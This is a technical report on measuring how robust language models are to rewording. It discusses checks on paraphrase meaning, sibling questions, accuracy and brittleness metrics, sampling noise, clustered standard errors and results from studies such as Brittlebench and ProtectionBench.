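Romanou and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.962 between original prompts and their altered versions, excluding paraphrases. They take this as evidence that the changes preserve meaning. To judge the number, a reader would also need the average for pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. If changing one number in a question also gives about 0.96, a score that high is weak evidence that two prompts ask the same question.

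Entailment is closer to the partition model. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Some programs estimate how likely it is that one text entails another. Faghih and colleagues used one called BART-large-MNLI and required a score of at least 0.75 in both directions, from the original to the paraphrase and back. Testing only one direction could treat the question about Lovelace's birthday as the same as the one about her birth month, because the first entails the second.

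However, the program learned mostly from pairs of statements, and questions are neither true nor false. Groenendijk and Stokhof define entailment between questions exactly, but the program's scores may not follow their definition. A tester could turn each question into a statement by adding the correct answer, but then both of Schaffer's questions would become "The cat is on the mat".

A language model can act as a judge if the tester explains the criterion in a prompt. This is more flexible than a score, and a capable model will detect a missing "not", but the result depends on the model and the instructions. Faghih and colleagues have the judge decide whether two questions have the same intent, imply the same thing, rest on the same assumptions and can be answered in the same way. The judge gives a single "yes" or "no" for all four conditions, so a "no" doesn't show which one failed. A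 judge that gives more weight to one condition than another may also answer "yes" when it shouldn't.

The number of paraphrases kept depended heavily on the choice of judge. With GPT-4.1-mini as the only judge, Faghih and colleagues kept an average of 8.44 paraphrases for each question in GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. The average fell to 4.37 when they added GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge that also had to approve, and to 7.30 when they used GPT-5 as the second judge instead. The two second judges therefore disagreed about a large share of the paraphrases, even though all three models come from OpenAI.

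Researchers usually measure the other tests against the judgments of human annotators, but annotators also make mistakes. They may overlook a changed number in a long word problem, and without medical training they may not know that a beta blocker is a beta-adrenergic antagonist. They can also disagree about what the criterion means. Two annotators may both understand "Why did Art eat fruit?" but disagree about whether "Why did Art choose fruit over chocolate?" asks the same thing.

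### Writing the paraphrases

Writing each paraphrase by hand is the simplest method, but it is slow. It is faster to use templates, where a tester writes several versions of a pattern, such as "Who wrote X?" and "Who is the author of X?", and a program fills in the titles. Someone can then check each pattern instead of every question, though a pattern may not fit every case. For example, "Who is the author of X?" assumes that X has one author. PopQA-TP, the dataset on which Lauriola and colleagues tested Mixtral, has about 118,000 paraphrases in 14,000 question sets.

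Researchers can also collect real questions that people have asked. Lauriola and colleagues used a dataset of 15,000 questions, each with 30 similar ones that annotators had labelled as equivalent or not. Testers can also use the pairs that look alike but are not equivalent to measure how often an automatic check wrongly labels such pairs as equivalent.

In most recent studies, a language model writes the paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a different hint each time to make the paraphrases more varied. Some hints were about structure, such as reordering the clauses, switching between active and passive voice, or making the sentence a little shorter or longer. Others were about tone, such as formal, casual or confident. Even hints that seem harmless can change a question's meaning. Shortening a question can remove a condition, and a confident tone can turn an open question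 into one that assumes its answer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave much more detailed instructions for rewording prompts in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. Their benchmark, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which a person or animal faces little risk while a nearby object is about to be damaged, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. In one, rain starts to fall on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each prompt once, keeping the person or animal, the object, the setting, the physical conditions, all numbers and times, and the order of the two options. It was not allowed to add dangers, moral rules, a third option or any conclusion about the risks.

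### How well do the checks work?

After the automatic checks, Faghih and colleagues had five annotators judge about 1,250 pairs of questions. The annotators agreed with the automatic result for 98.0 percent of pairs from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 96.9 percent from SimpleQA, which tests short facts. Agreement was lower for mathematics, at 94.6 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 92.4 percent on GSM8K. Mathematics problems contain more numbers and conditions, so a rewording has more chances to introduce an error. With a stricter check by two models, agreement on GSM8K rose to about 97.7 percent.

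These percentages are for pairs, and errors add up when a question set has many paraphrases. Suppose that 7.6 percent of the GSM8K paraphrases ask something different, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a set with 8.44 paraphrases contains at least one bad one is then

1 − 0.924^8.44 ≈ 0.49.

About half of the sets would be affected. The real share is probably lower, because bad paraphrases tend to cluster on questions that are hard to reword, and some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes. But a check that is right 92 percent of the time is much less reassuring if the tester requires a correct answer to every wording in a set.

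*Brittlebench* reports a higher figure, but for a narrower set of changes. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,400 prompts that they had changed by adding typing errors, deleting common words, or joining or splitting words. GPT-5 classified all but five (99.8 percent) as keeping all crucial information. In one kind of failure, splitting or altering the phrase "greater than" changed the logic of the question. In another, deleting "of" or "to" made it unclear how two quantities were related.

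Human checks suggest a somewhat lower rate. Three experts judged 35 prompts for each combination of benchmark and type of change, and their agreement with GPT-5 was 94 percent. GPT-5 almost never reported a failure, so if this figure refers to the same yes-or-no judgement, nearly all the disagreements must be over prompts that the experts thought had lost something important. The experts' own rate would then be close to 94 percent. They also disagreed with each other in about one case in ten.

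GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in *Brittlebench*, and three annotators separately rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. About 98 percent of the ratings were 4 or 5. The researchers mixed in some deliberately bad paraphrases to get the annotators to use the low end of the scale and to reveal careless rating. A high quality rating is weaker evidence that two questions are the same than a direct judgement would be, because a fluent paraphrase with one small change of meaning might get a 4.

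Li and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, to check each rewrite without access to each other's verdicts. Each judge gave separate verdicts on whether the rewrite had the same meaning, kept every required condition, was in natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped a rewrite if it failed any criterion with either judge. They did not repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to decide which to keep. This left 262 of the 285 rewrites, or 92 percent, with at least one for each of the 34 physical situations in the benchmark.

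They then read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning. If the sample was random, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6 percent. Small differences can also pass every check. In the rewrite about the spaniel, "Which would you deal with first" became "Which would you attend to first". "Attend to" suggests caring for someone a little more than "deal with" does, which could matter in a test of whether models put living things first.

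### Meaning drift

Meaning drift is an unintended change in what a question asks. It can look like a fault in the model. For example, if a paraphrase of a word problem leaves out a shop's discount, a model that answers the new problem correctly will give a different number, and the tester will mark it wrong.

Faghih and colleagues describe their measurements as conservative lower bounds on how much rewording affects models, because users' wording varies more than the study's filtered paraphrases. But meaning drift can have the opposite effect, since a paraphrase that asks something else can make a model look less stable than it is. The measurements are lower bounds only if drift has a smaller effect than the missing variety. The main findings stayed much the same with the stricter checks, which suggests that drift doesn't explain most of the changes in the models' answers.

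Drift can also make a question easier. A paraphrase may add a clue or replace an unusual word with a common one without changing the reference answer. Romanou and colleagues suspect that paraphrases written by language models are generally easier. In their tests, such paraphrases usually lowered a model's accuracy less than typing errors did, and sometimes raised it. This may be because models handle rewording well, because a language model tidies up a question as it rewrites it, or because models do better with text written by models.

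If the second explanation is right, a test that uses only such paraphrases will underestimate how often users have problems, since users don't tidy up their questions first. Such a test can also favour some models over others. In Faghih and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, judged whether they kept the meaning, helped grade the answers to factual questions and was also one of the models tested. Li and colleagues avoided part of this problem because they did not test Gemini 3.8 Flash, but GLM 5.3 Flash was both a judge and one of the models they tested.

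A tester can check for this effect by having people paraphrase a sample of the same questions and comparing the models' accuracy on both versions. The comparison is fair only if the same annotators check both versions, because people who write freely may also change the meaning more often. Using writers with different backgrounds, including some non-native speakers, also helps, since ten paraphrases by one careful editor may be as uniform as ten by a language model.

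### Siblings need a stated relation

For a sibling question, the tester changes the meaning on purpose and has to say in advance whether and how the correct answer should change. ProtectionBench includes two kinds of sibling that illustrate this. In one of the original prompts, a healthy cat jumps from a table towards a thick carpet just as a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor, and the model can redirect only one of them. The cup faces the greater harm. In one sibling, a rubber ball replaces the cat, and the ball and the cup both slip off a table above a tiled floor, so the cup still faces the greater harm. In another, the cat falls from a high balcony towards stone while the cup falls towards a padded box, so the cat now faces the greater harm.

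Li and colleagues label only which side faces the greater physical harm, without claiming that saving the cup is morally correct. With such a label, testers can use questions that have no agreed right answer, as long as people agree on the relation. They used an original prompt only if at least four of five reviewers, who had not seen any model's answers, agreed that the object faced the greater harm, that everyday knowledge was enough to see this, and that no missing detail would change the comparison.

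Both siblings change several details at once. In the first, the ball is not alive, but it also slips, whereas the cat jumped on purpose, and it falls towards tiles instead of a carpet. If a model's choice changes, any of these differences could be the reason. The second changes the height of the fall, whether the cat is in control and what both of them will land on. It shows whether a model responds to a large change in danger, but not which detail caused the response. To find that out, a tester would have to change the details one at a time.

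### A written specification

A tester can record all these decisions in a short document before running any model. The following example is for the item "Is 97 prime?", with the reference answer "yes", which tests whether a model can tell primes from other two-digit numbers without using a tool.

| Part of the question set | What stays fixed | What varies, and how far | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
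| Paraphrases, such as "Is 97 a prime number?" | The number 97, the property of being prime, and "yes" meaning that 97 is prime | Words and word order; a definition may replace "prime", but seeing that the question is the same must not require a theorem | Yes to all |
| Reversed wording: "Is 97 composite?" | The number 97 and the two complete answers | Which of them "yes" stands for | No |
| Siblings about 49, 77, 79, 83, 89 and 91 | The original wording, apart from the number | The number, which must have two digits and not be divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | No for 49, 77 and 91; yes for 79, 83 and 89 |
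| Implied question: "Is 97 divisible by 7?" | The number 97 | The property, which must be one that no prime above 7 has | No |

The siblings are three primes and three composite numbers, so a model that always gives the same answer gets half of them wrong. They exclude numbers divisible by 2, 3 or 5, because a model could identify those as composite with a shortcut. The choice of siblings depends on the purpose of the test.

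The specification should also list what the wordings must not contain. For this item, that includes hints such as "remember to try 7", false assumptions such as "Why is 97 composite?", and any opinion about the answer. The system prompt, sampling settings and instructions about answer format should stay the same for every question in the set. Otherwise, a difference in one of these might change the model's answer.

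Finally, the document should say who will check the questions and what happens to the ones that fail. For "Is 97 prime?", a program can calculate the reference answers, and two people can check that each paraphrase keeps the number, the property and the meaning of "yes". If either person rejects a paraphrase, the tester drops it and records the reason. The tester should fix the final list before seeing any model's answers, because someone who has seen a model fail on a paraphrase may be too quick to blame the paraphrase.

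## How are the answers to a question set scored?

After a model has answered every wording in every question set, the tester summarizes the right and wrong answers in a few numbers. The choice of numbers can make the same results look good or poor. In the example below, a model has answered four items, each in its original wording and three paraphrases. A 1 means a correct answer and a 0 means a wrong one.

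| Item | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Accuracy and disagreement

An ordinary benchmark reports only original accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right in the original wording. Here it is three out of four, or 0.75. Mean accuracy is the average of the last column, which is 0.5. Strict accuracy is the share of items where every answer is correct. Only item A qualifies, so it is 0.25. Best-case accuracy is the share of items with at least one correct answer. Items A, B and C qualify, so it is 0.75.

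If the original is one of the wordings tested, original accuracy is always at least as high as strict accuracy and at most as high as best-case accuracy. It can be higher or lower than mean accuracy. In this example, the model does best on the original wordings and gets 5 of 12 answers right (0.42) on the paraphrases. A tester who suspects that a model has memorised the benchmark should therefore report accuracy on the paraphrases separately.

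Other scores measure how often the answers change. Faghih and colleagues find the majority answer for each set, the one the model gives most often across the wordings. Their flip rate is the share of items with a wrong majority answer, among those the model gets right in the original wording. Items A, B and C qualify, and only C has a wrong majority answer, so the flip rate is 1/3. A flip rate could also count individual paraphrases. Items A, B and C have nine paraphrases between them, and the model gets four wrong, so this flip rate is 4/9, or 0.44. Flip rates from two studies are comparable only if both use the same definition.

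The share of sets with conflicting answers is 0.5, because B and C each contain both right and wrong answers. This figure treats all wrong answers as the same. If the model answered "film" to two wordings of item D and "English" to the other two, those answers also conflict, and the share rises to 0.75.

The accuracy scores also work for sibling questions, as long as each has its own reference answer. The measures of disagreement don't, because sibling questions can have different correct answers. A model that answers yes to both "Is 97 prime?" and "Is 91 prime?" gives the same answer twice, but the second is wrong.

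### Models with the same mean accuracy

Suppose one model answers half of the items correctly in every wording and the other half in none. Another model answers every item correctly in half of its wordings. Both have a mean accuracy of 0.5, but the first has a strict accuracy of 0.5 and the second has a strict accuracy of 0. The best-case accuracy is 0.5 for the first model and 1 for the second.

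Which model is better depends on what happens to a wrong answer. A programmer who can test each piece of code a model writes may prefer the second model, since rewording the request will eventually produce code that works. A company that sends answers to customers without checking them would do better with the first.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, plot how accuracy across wordings varies between items. For each threshold between 0 and 1, the curve gives the percentage of items that the model answers correctly in at least that share of wordings. In the table above, three items reach a threshold of 0.25, two reach 0.5 and one reaches 1. The area under the curve equals mean accuracy, but two models with the same mean can have very differently shaped curves. If their curves cross exactly once, the model with the higher curve at high thresholds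 does at least as well on strict accuracy, however many wordings the tester uses, and no better on best-case accuracy.

To measure how much one correct answer shows, the same study uses the probability that a model that has answered one wording of an item correctly will also answer another wording of it correctly. In the table, the correct answers to item A can be paired with another wording in 12 ways, those to B in 9 and those to C in 3. The second answer is correct in all 12 pairs for A, 6 for B and none for C. The probability is therefore 18 out of 24, or 0.75, compared with a 0.5 probability of a correct answer to a wording picked at random from the whole table.

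### How much of the variation comes from wording?

Some answers are wrong because the item is hard for the model, and others because of how the tester phrased it. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a the share of correct answers for the item, and m the mean for the whole table. Then

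Y − m = (a − m) + (Y − a).

The tester squares both sides and averages over the table. The cross term, 2(a − m)(Y − a), averages to zero because the values of Y − a within each item add up to zero. This leaves

average of (Y − m)² = average of (a − m)² + average of (Y − a)²,

or total variance = item part + wording part.

In the example, every answer is 0.5 away from the mean, so the total variance is 0.5², or 0.25. The items' shares of correct answers differ from the mean by 0.5, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.5, and the squares of these differences average 0.156. An item with a share a of correct answers has a variance of a(1 − a), which is 0 for A and D and 0.1875 for B and C. The wording part is the average of these four variances, 0.094. Dividing it by the total variance gives a brittleness of 0.375.

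Brittleness is a share of the variance, so it can be high even for a model that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model gets every item right in 19 wordings out of 20. Its items do not differ in difficulty, so all the variance comes from wording and its brittleness is 1. Another model always gets 40 percent of items right, always gets 40 percent wrong, and gets the rest right in half of their wordings. Its brittleness is only 0.2, but its mean accuracy is 0.5, compared with 0.95 for the first model. The wording parts are almost equal, at 0.0475 for the first model and 0.05 for the second. Romanou and colleagues similarly suggest that on benchmarks where most of the variance comes from changes to the prompt, many models have become about equally good at the underlying task. A tester should therefore report the wording part and mean accuracy next to brittleness.

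Using only a few wordings also makes brittleness look lower than it is. If the four wordings are a random sample from many possible ones, the measured variance within items averages three quarters of its true size, and some of the effect of wording shows up as differences between items. Correcting for this raises the estimate in the example from 0.375 to about 0.5.

### Separating wording from random sampling

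When a model samples its answers, asking each wording only once can make chance look like an effect of wording. Suppose wording makes no difference to a model, and it has a 75 percent chance of getting item B right each time. One answer to each of the four wordings will include exactly one mistake 42 percent of the time. Another model might always answer the first three wordings correctly and always fail the fourth. Both models can produce the row 1, 1, 1, 0.

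Asking each wording ten times would distinguish the two models. The first would get about seven or eight answers right under every wording, while the second would get all ten right under three wordings and none under the fourth. With repeated runs, the variance can be split into parts for items, wordings and runs. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they describe the variance they attribute to wording as an upper limit on the effect of changing the prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks graded by language models, uses three runs because a design with one run "cannot compute its own noise floor".

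Averaging over runs reduces chance variation but doesn't remove it. With ten runs and a 75 percent chance of success, the average for a wording still has a variance of 0.1875 / 10, or about 0.019. The tester has to subtract this from the variance between wordings before attributing the rest to wording.

In their later study, Faghih and colleagues used a simpler comparison. They gave four models each question in seven wordings and sampled five answers per wording. They compared how often two answers to a question differed in correctness when the wording was the same and when it was different. The difference between these two rates is due to wording, and it was clearly above zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

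Repeating the whole test and comparing average scores is less informative. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) ran its evaluation three times, and accuracy varied much less between runs than it fell when queries were reworded, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. But a steady average doesn't show how much of the change on a given item comes from sampling.

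### Should the tester switch sampling off?

Switching sampling off removes most but not all of the chance variation, because the software that runs the models does not always carry out its calculations in exactly the same way. When Faghih and colleagues repeated a test under identical settings with sampling off, between 1.2 and 2.3 percent of the answers to paraphrases changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

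It can also exaggerate the effect of wording. In the "Greek" example, the model went from always right to always wrong when the probability of the correct answer fell by ten percentage points. A user who gets sampled answers would find the model only slightly less accurate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing the randomness of a model's answers just to make scores less noisy, because doing so can also change the average score. In one of his examples, the probability of a correct answer to a true-or-false question is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 1. Mean accuracy is 2/3 when the model samples its answers. Turning sampling off raises it to 3/4, because the model then correctly answers every question for which that probability is above 1/2.

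Miller suggests two alternatives. If the model answers in a single token, the tester can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which needs no sampling. Otherwise, the tester can ask each question several times and average the results. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, asking twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. Repetition can't reduce the variance by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

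Miller makes an exception for a tester who wants to study the model with sampling off. The exception covers studies of how wording affects a model's most probable answer, but the results of these studies may not apply to services that use sampling.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes a way to plan the number of wordings and runs, using a branch of statistics called generalizability theory. The tester first runs a small study to estimate how much of the variance comes from each source, then calculates how precise larger designs would be. The paper deals with models that rate texts, but the same approach works for question sets. If an item has w wordings with r runs each, the variance of its estimated accuracy is

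(wording variance) / w + (run variance) / (w × r).

Suppose the variance between wordings and the variance between repeated runs of the same wording are both 0.1, and the tester can collect 20 answers per item. Asking 20 wordings once each gives an estimate of mean accuracy with a variance of 0.01, while asking 5 wordings four times each gives 0.025. New wordings therefore improve the estimate more than repeated runs do. But the tester can't separate the effect of wording from chance with only one run per wording, so a sensible compromise is to repeat only some of the wordings.

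### How many wordings?

Strict accuracy falls as the tester adds wordings, even if the model stays the same. If a model has a 95 percent chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, its chance of answering all of them correctly is 77 percent for five wordings, 60 percent for ten and 36 percent for twenty. Real errors tend to cluster on certain items, so strict accuracy usually falls more slowly than this.

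A strict score therefore means little without the number of wordings behind it. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues solve this by estimating strict accuracy for a fixed number of wordings, k, from a larger set. If the model answers c of an item's n wordings correctly, the item's score is the share of all groups of k wordings in which every answer is correct:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

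where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Item B has six pairs of wordings, and both answers are correct in three of them, so its score for two wordings is 0.5. Averaging over the four items gives the following results.

| Wordings per item | Strict accuracy | Best-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

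Using the same k for every item also prevents a bias within a single study. After the checks on meaning, some items may have ten paraphrases left and others only five, and the items with ten would have more chances to fail.

Best-case accuracy can rise as wordings are added, because each one gives a model another chance to guess correctly. A model that picks at random among four options has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. A high best-case score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the answers but sometimes fails to retrieve them.

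Strict accuracy also turns small errors in the test into large errors in the score. If the grader has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each correct answer, a perfect model will pass all ten wordings only 82 percent of the time. Bad paraphrases have the same effect. Testers should check the wordings and grades in at least a sample of failed sets before attributing the failures to the model.

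The type of question matters as much as the number. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, require a model to pass ten "cousin prompts" for each item. Some of these are paraphrases. Others, which this report calls sibling questions, add an instruction or change a requirement, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. A low overall score could therefore mean that the model is sensitive to wording or that it can't meet the changed requirement. Dong and colleagues report separate scores for each type of change, which shows where the failures come from.

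### What a perfect score allows

Even if a model answers every wording of an item correctly, it may still fail on wordings that the tester didn't try. Suppose it answers 20 randomly chosen wordings without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14 percent. To lower this limit to 1 percent, the tester would need 299 wordings without a failure.

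Few items have 299 natural paraphrases, but a tester can learn more by looking at many items together. If 100 randomly chosen items each pass all 20 wordings, then at the same confidence level, at most about 3 percent of similar items would fail at least one of 20 wordings. This limit applies to the group and doesn't guarantee that any particular item has a failure rate below 14 percent.

These calculations require a random sample of wordings, which twenty paraphrases by one language model are not.

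### Why paraphrases are not independent data

A test with 100 questions, each worded ten ways, produces 1,000 answers, but these contain less information than answers to 1,000 unrelated questions. If a model hasn't learned a fact, it will probably get most wordings of a question about it wrong. A tester who treats the answers as independent will report a margin of error that is too small.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a new sample of questions. Clustered standard errors take account of the links between answers. Miller gives the formula

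SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × the sum of (s − m)(s′ − m) over all ordered pairs of different answers within each set,

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n the number of answers, m their mean, and s and s′ the scores of the two answers. The product is positive when both answers are above the mean or both are below it, so sets with consistent answers increase the standard error. In the example of four items, the ordinary standard error is 0.13 and the clustered one is 0.20. Four items are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but the calculation shows the direction of the correction.

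The correction can be large. Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for real results on MGSM, a benchmark that asks each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The clustered error was 1.9 times the ordinary one. On DROP, where many questions are about the same passage, it was three times the ordinary one. *evalci* (2026) is a free software library that makes such corrections from item-level results.

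Brittleness determines how much information extra wordings add. The correlation between two answers to the same item is roughly 1 minus brittleness. If that correlation is 0.5, ten wordings of each of 100 items give about as much information as 182 independent answers, and adding more wordings can't raise that number above 200. Adding items therefore improves the precision of mean accuracy more than adding wordings does. But measuring strict accuracy and brittleness requires at least two wordings per item.

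Testing two wordings of half the items takes as many prompts as one ordinary run of the benchmark. Faghih and colleagues simulated this design with their own data. On all but the smallest of six benchmarks, which has 106 items, the estimates of mean accuracy were about as precise as estimates of ordinary accuracy from one wording of the same number of items. Estimates of strict accuracy over two wordings were also precise on the four benchmarks with at least 600 items, but not on the smaller ones.

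To compare two models, a tester should give both the same wordings and calculate the difference in their scores for each question set. Hard items tend to lower both scores, so much of the variation cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, the smallest difference that an ordinary comparison can detect is about 11 percentage points. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

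Adding more items does not remove some errors. If a language model grades the answers and tends to favour one system, it will favour that system on new items too. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that only adding more judges can reduce this error.

### Which wordings should count, and how much?

Mean accuracy usually gives every wording in a set the same weight. On item B, the model fails only on the last paraphrase, so its score is 0.75. If 70 percent of users phrase the question that way and the rest use the other wordings, only 30 percent of all users will get a correct answer, compared with 99 percent if only 1 percent phrase it that way.

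A developer who wants to predict how often users will get correct answers should therefore sample wordings from real use, or weight each wording by how common it is. Faghih and colleagues weight their paraphrases equally and acknowledge that these are not a sample of what users write. Weighting by frequency requires records of real questions, which outside researchers seldom have.

Frequency weights can also hide failures that affect a small group. If 3 percent of users write in a dialect that the model handles badly, their wordings will hardly affect the average. The tester can report accuracy for each group or give each group the same weight.

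Equal weights are easier to apply and don't depend on one company's users, but the score depends on which wordings the tester lists. Adding five near-copies of one paraphrase gives that phrasing six times its previous weight relative to the others. To avoid this, the tester can group similar wordings, calculate accuracy within each group and average over the groups.

A third approach is to search for wordings on which the model fails, as Yu and colleagues did with their paraphrase generator. The result is a poor guide to how the model performs for ordinary users, but the approach suits a developer who wants to fix faults, or a service that people may try to mislead. The result depends on how hard the tester searches, so a report should state how many wordings were tried and how they were found. The 14 percent calculation does not apply when a search finds nothing, because the wordings were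 not a random sample.

### Scores and the safety condition

Mean accuracy resembles reliability, since it measures how often the model is right. Strict accuracy resembles the safety condition of Williamson and Sosa, which allows no error in any nearby case. Pritchard's example of a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time would score well on mean accuracy, but over several hundred jumps it would almost certainly fail on strict accuracy.

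Strict accuracy counts a declined answer as a failure, but declining doesn't count against safety if the user forms no belief. A tester can get closer to measuring safety by counting the items for which the original answer is correct and no other wording produces a wrong answer. Requiring a correct original answer prevents a model from passing by declining every question.

Pritchard's version of safety, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, requires a true belief in all of the closest worlds and most of the other nearby ones. A tester can base a less demanding, two-level pass rule on this by dividing the wordings into a core group and an outer group. An item passes if the model correctly answers every core wording and at least, say, 90 percent of the outer ones. Pritchard gives no figure for "most", so the tester has to choose one.

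In the example table, suppose the original and the first paraphrase are the core wordings, and the model passes an item if it answers both of them and at least one of the other two wordings correctly. It passes items A and B, but fails C because it misses a core wording and D because it misses every wording. The score is 0.5, compared with a strict accuracy of 0.25. The difference grows with the number of wordings. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of answering each wording correctly has only a 28 percent chance of answering all 25 wordings of an item correctly. If 5 of them are core wordings and the model needs 18 of the other 20, its chance of passing is 72 percent.

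How well the rule works depends on how the wordings are grouped. For Pritchard, a possible world is close if little would have to change for it to be actual, so the core group should contain the wordings that a user could most easily have chosen. These are not always the ones that share the most words with the original, because a wording can have exactly the same words in an order that hardly anyone would write. The tester should settle the groups, like the list of wordings, before seeing any answers.

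Even a well-chosen outer group can hide a pattern in a model's mistakes. The model might pass every item while making all its permitted mistakes on questions written by people still learning the language. Publishing the failed wordings along with the pass rate would let readers notice this.

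## How often do answers change when only the wording changes?

Rewording the questions in a benchmark usually moves a model's average score by a few percentage points, but it changes the results on a much larger share of individual questions. Typos and layout changes tend to lower scores more than paraphrases do. Part of the reported change comes from the tests themselves, because some paraphrases change the question's meaning and some graders reject correct answers.

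### Small changes in the average, larger ones underneath

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on two benchmarks of factual questions and two of mathematics. The models ranged from Qwen3-0.6B, with 0.6 billion weights, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Mean accuracy on the reworded questions was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the originals, and the largest gap was 7.3 points.

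They then compared the result on each original question (correct, incorrect or, for factual questions, not attempted) with the most common result across all its wordings. The two differed for up to 23 percent of questions, and up to 47.6 percent of question sets contained conflicting results. Both maximums come from Qwen3 models with 4 billion weights or fewer. For GPT-4.1, the two differed for 3 to 14 percent of questions, and 8 to 30 percent of question sets contained conflicting results, depending on the benchmark.

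The averages don't show these changes because gains and losses cancel. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 38.3 percent of the original questions in SimpleQA, the benchmark of short facts. For 11.3 percent of these, its most common result across wordings was not correct, which lowered its score by 4.3 percentage points. For 7.2 percent of the other questions, its most common result was correct, which raised its score by 4.4 points. The net change was 0.1 points, although nearly 9 percent of all the questions had switched between correct and not correct.

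Another 5 percent of the questions moved between a wrong answer and no attempt. Weak models switch between the two very often. On SimpleQA, 47 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's question sets contained conflicting results, but it gave a correct answer to any wording for only 2.4 percent of questions, so nearly all its conflicts were between wrong answers and declined ones. The wording affected whether the model tried to answer, but seldom whether it answered correctly. These changes still matter to users because a wrong answer, unlike a declined one, can mislead them, but they are a different fault from losing a correct answer.

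Faghih and colleagues report GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, meaning the share of question sets in which it got every wording right, as 70.0 percent in one table and 87.2 percent in another. Their other results rule out the higher figure. When two wordings were picked at random from the same set, GPT-4.1 got one right and the other wrong about 8 percent of the time. Even in an evenly split set, two random picks differ only half the time, so at least 15 percent of the sets must have contained both right and wrong answers. GPT-4.1 got at least one wording right in 96.5 percent of sets, so it can't have got every wording right in much more than 81 percent.

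### Does size or reasoning help?

Larger models' results changed less often on most benchmarks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the original result differed from the most common one for 23.3 percent of questions with Qwen3-0.6B and 6.2 percent with Qwen3-32B.

The Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out long reasoning first, so Faghih and colleagues could compare the same model in both modes. On MATH-500, reasoning cut the rate from 6.2 to 2.1 percent for the 32B model and from 23.3 to 11.5 percent for the smallest model. On SimpleQA, it raised the rate for four of the six sizes, including from 15.0 to 20.5 percent for the 32B model. This is probably because a model can work out a sum from any clear wording, but reasoning can't supply a fact that the model can't recall. Longer reasoning may also lead a model to guess under one wording and decline under another.

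Reasoning helped less with typing errors. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 answer multiple-choice questions with misspellings, missing common words or extra spaces, both directly and after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made its answers more accurate overall, but the errors lowered its accuracy by 2.38 percentage points with reasoning and 2.79 without. A judge model also rated the reasoning as worse when the question contained such errors.

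### Paraphrases, typing errors and layout

*Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues) compares paraphrases with other changes that should make no difference. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy eight models lost to each kind of change. Each figure is the loss from the most damaging change of that kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, so a typical change lowers accuracy by less.

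| Model | Typing errors, spacing and other word changes | Characters around the prompt | Added material, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
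| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases lowered the scores of seven of the eight models by about a point or less. GPT-5 is the exception, but Romanou and colleagues ran it at its minimum reasoning setting, so the result may not hold for the settings most people use. Newer models have superseded GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

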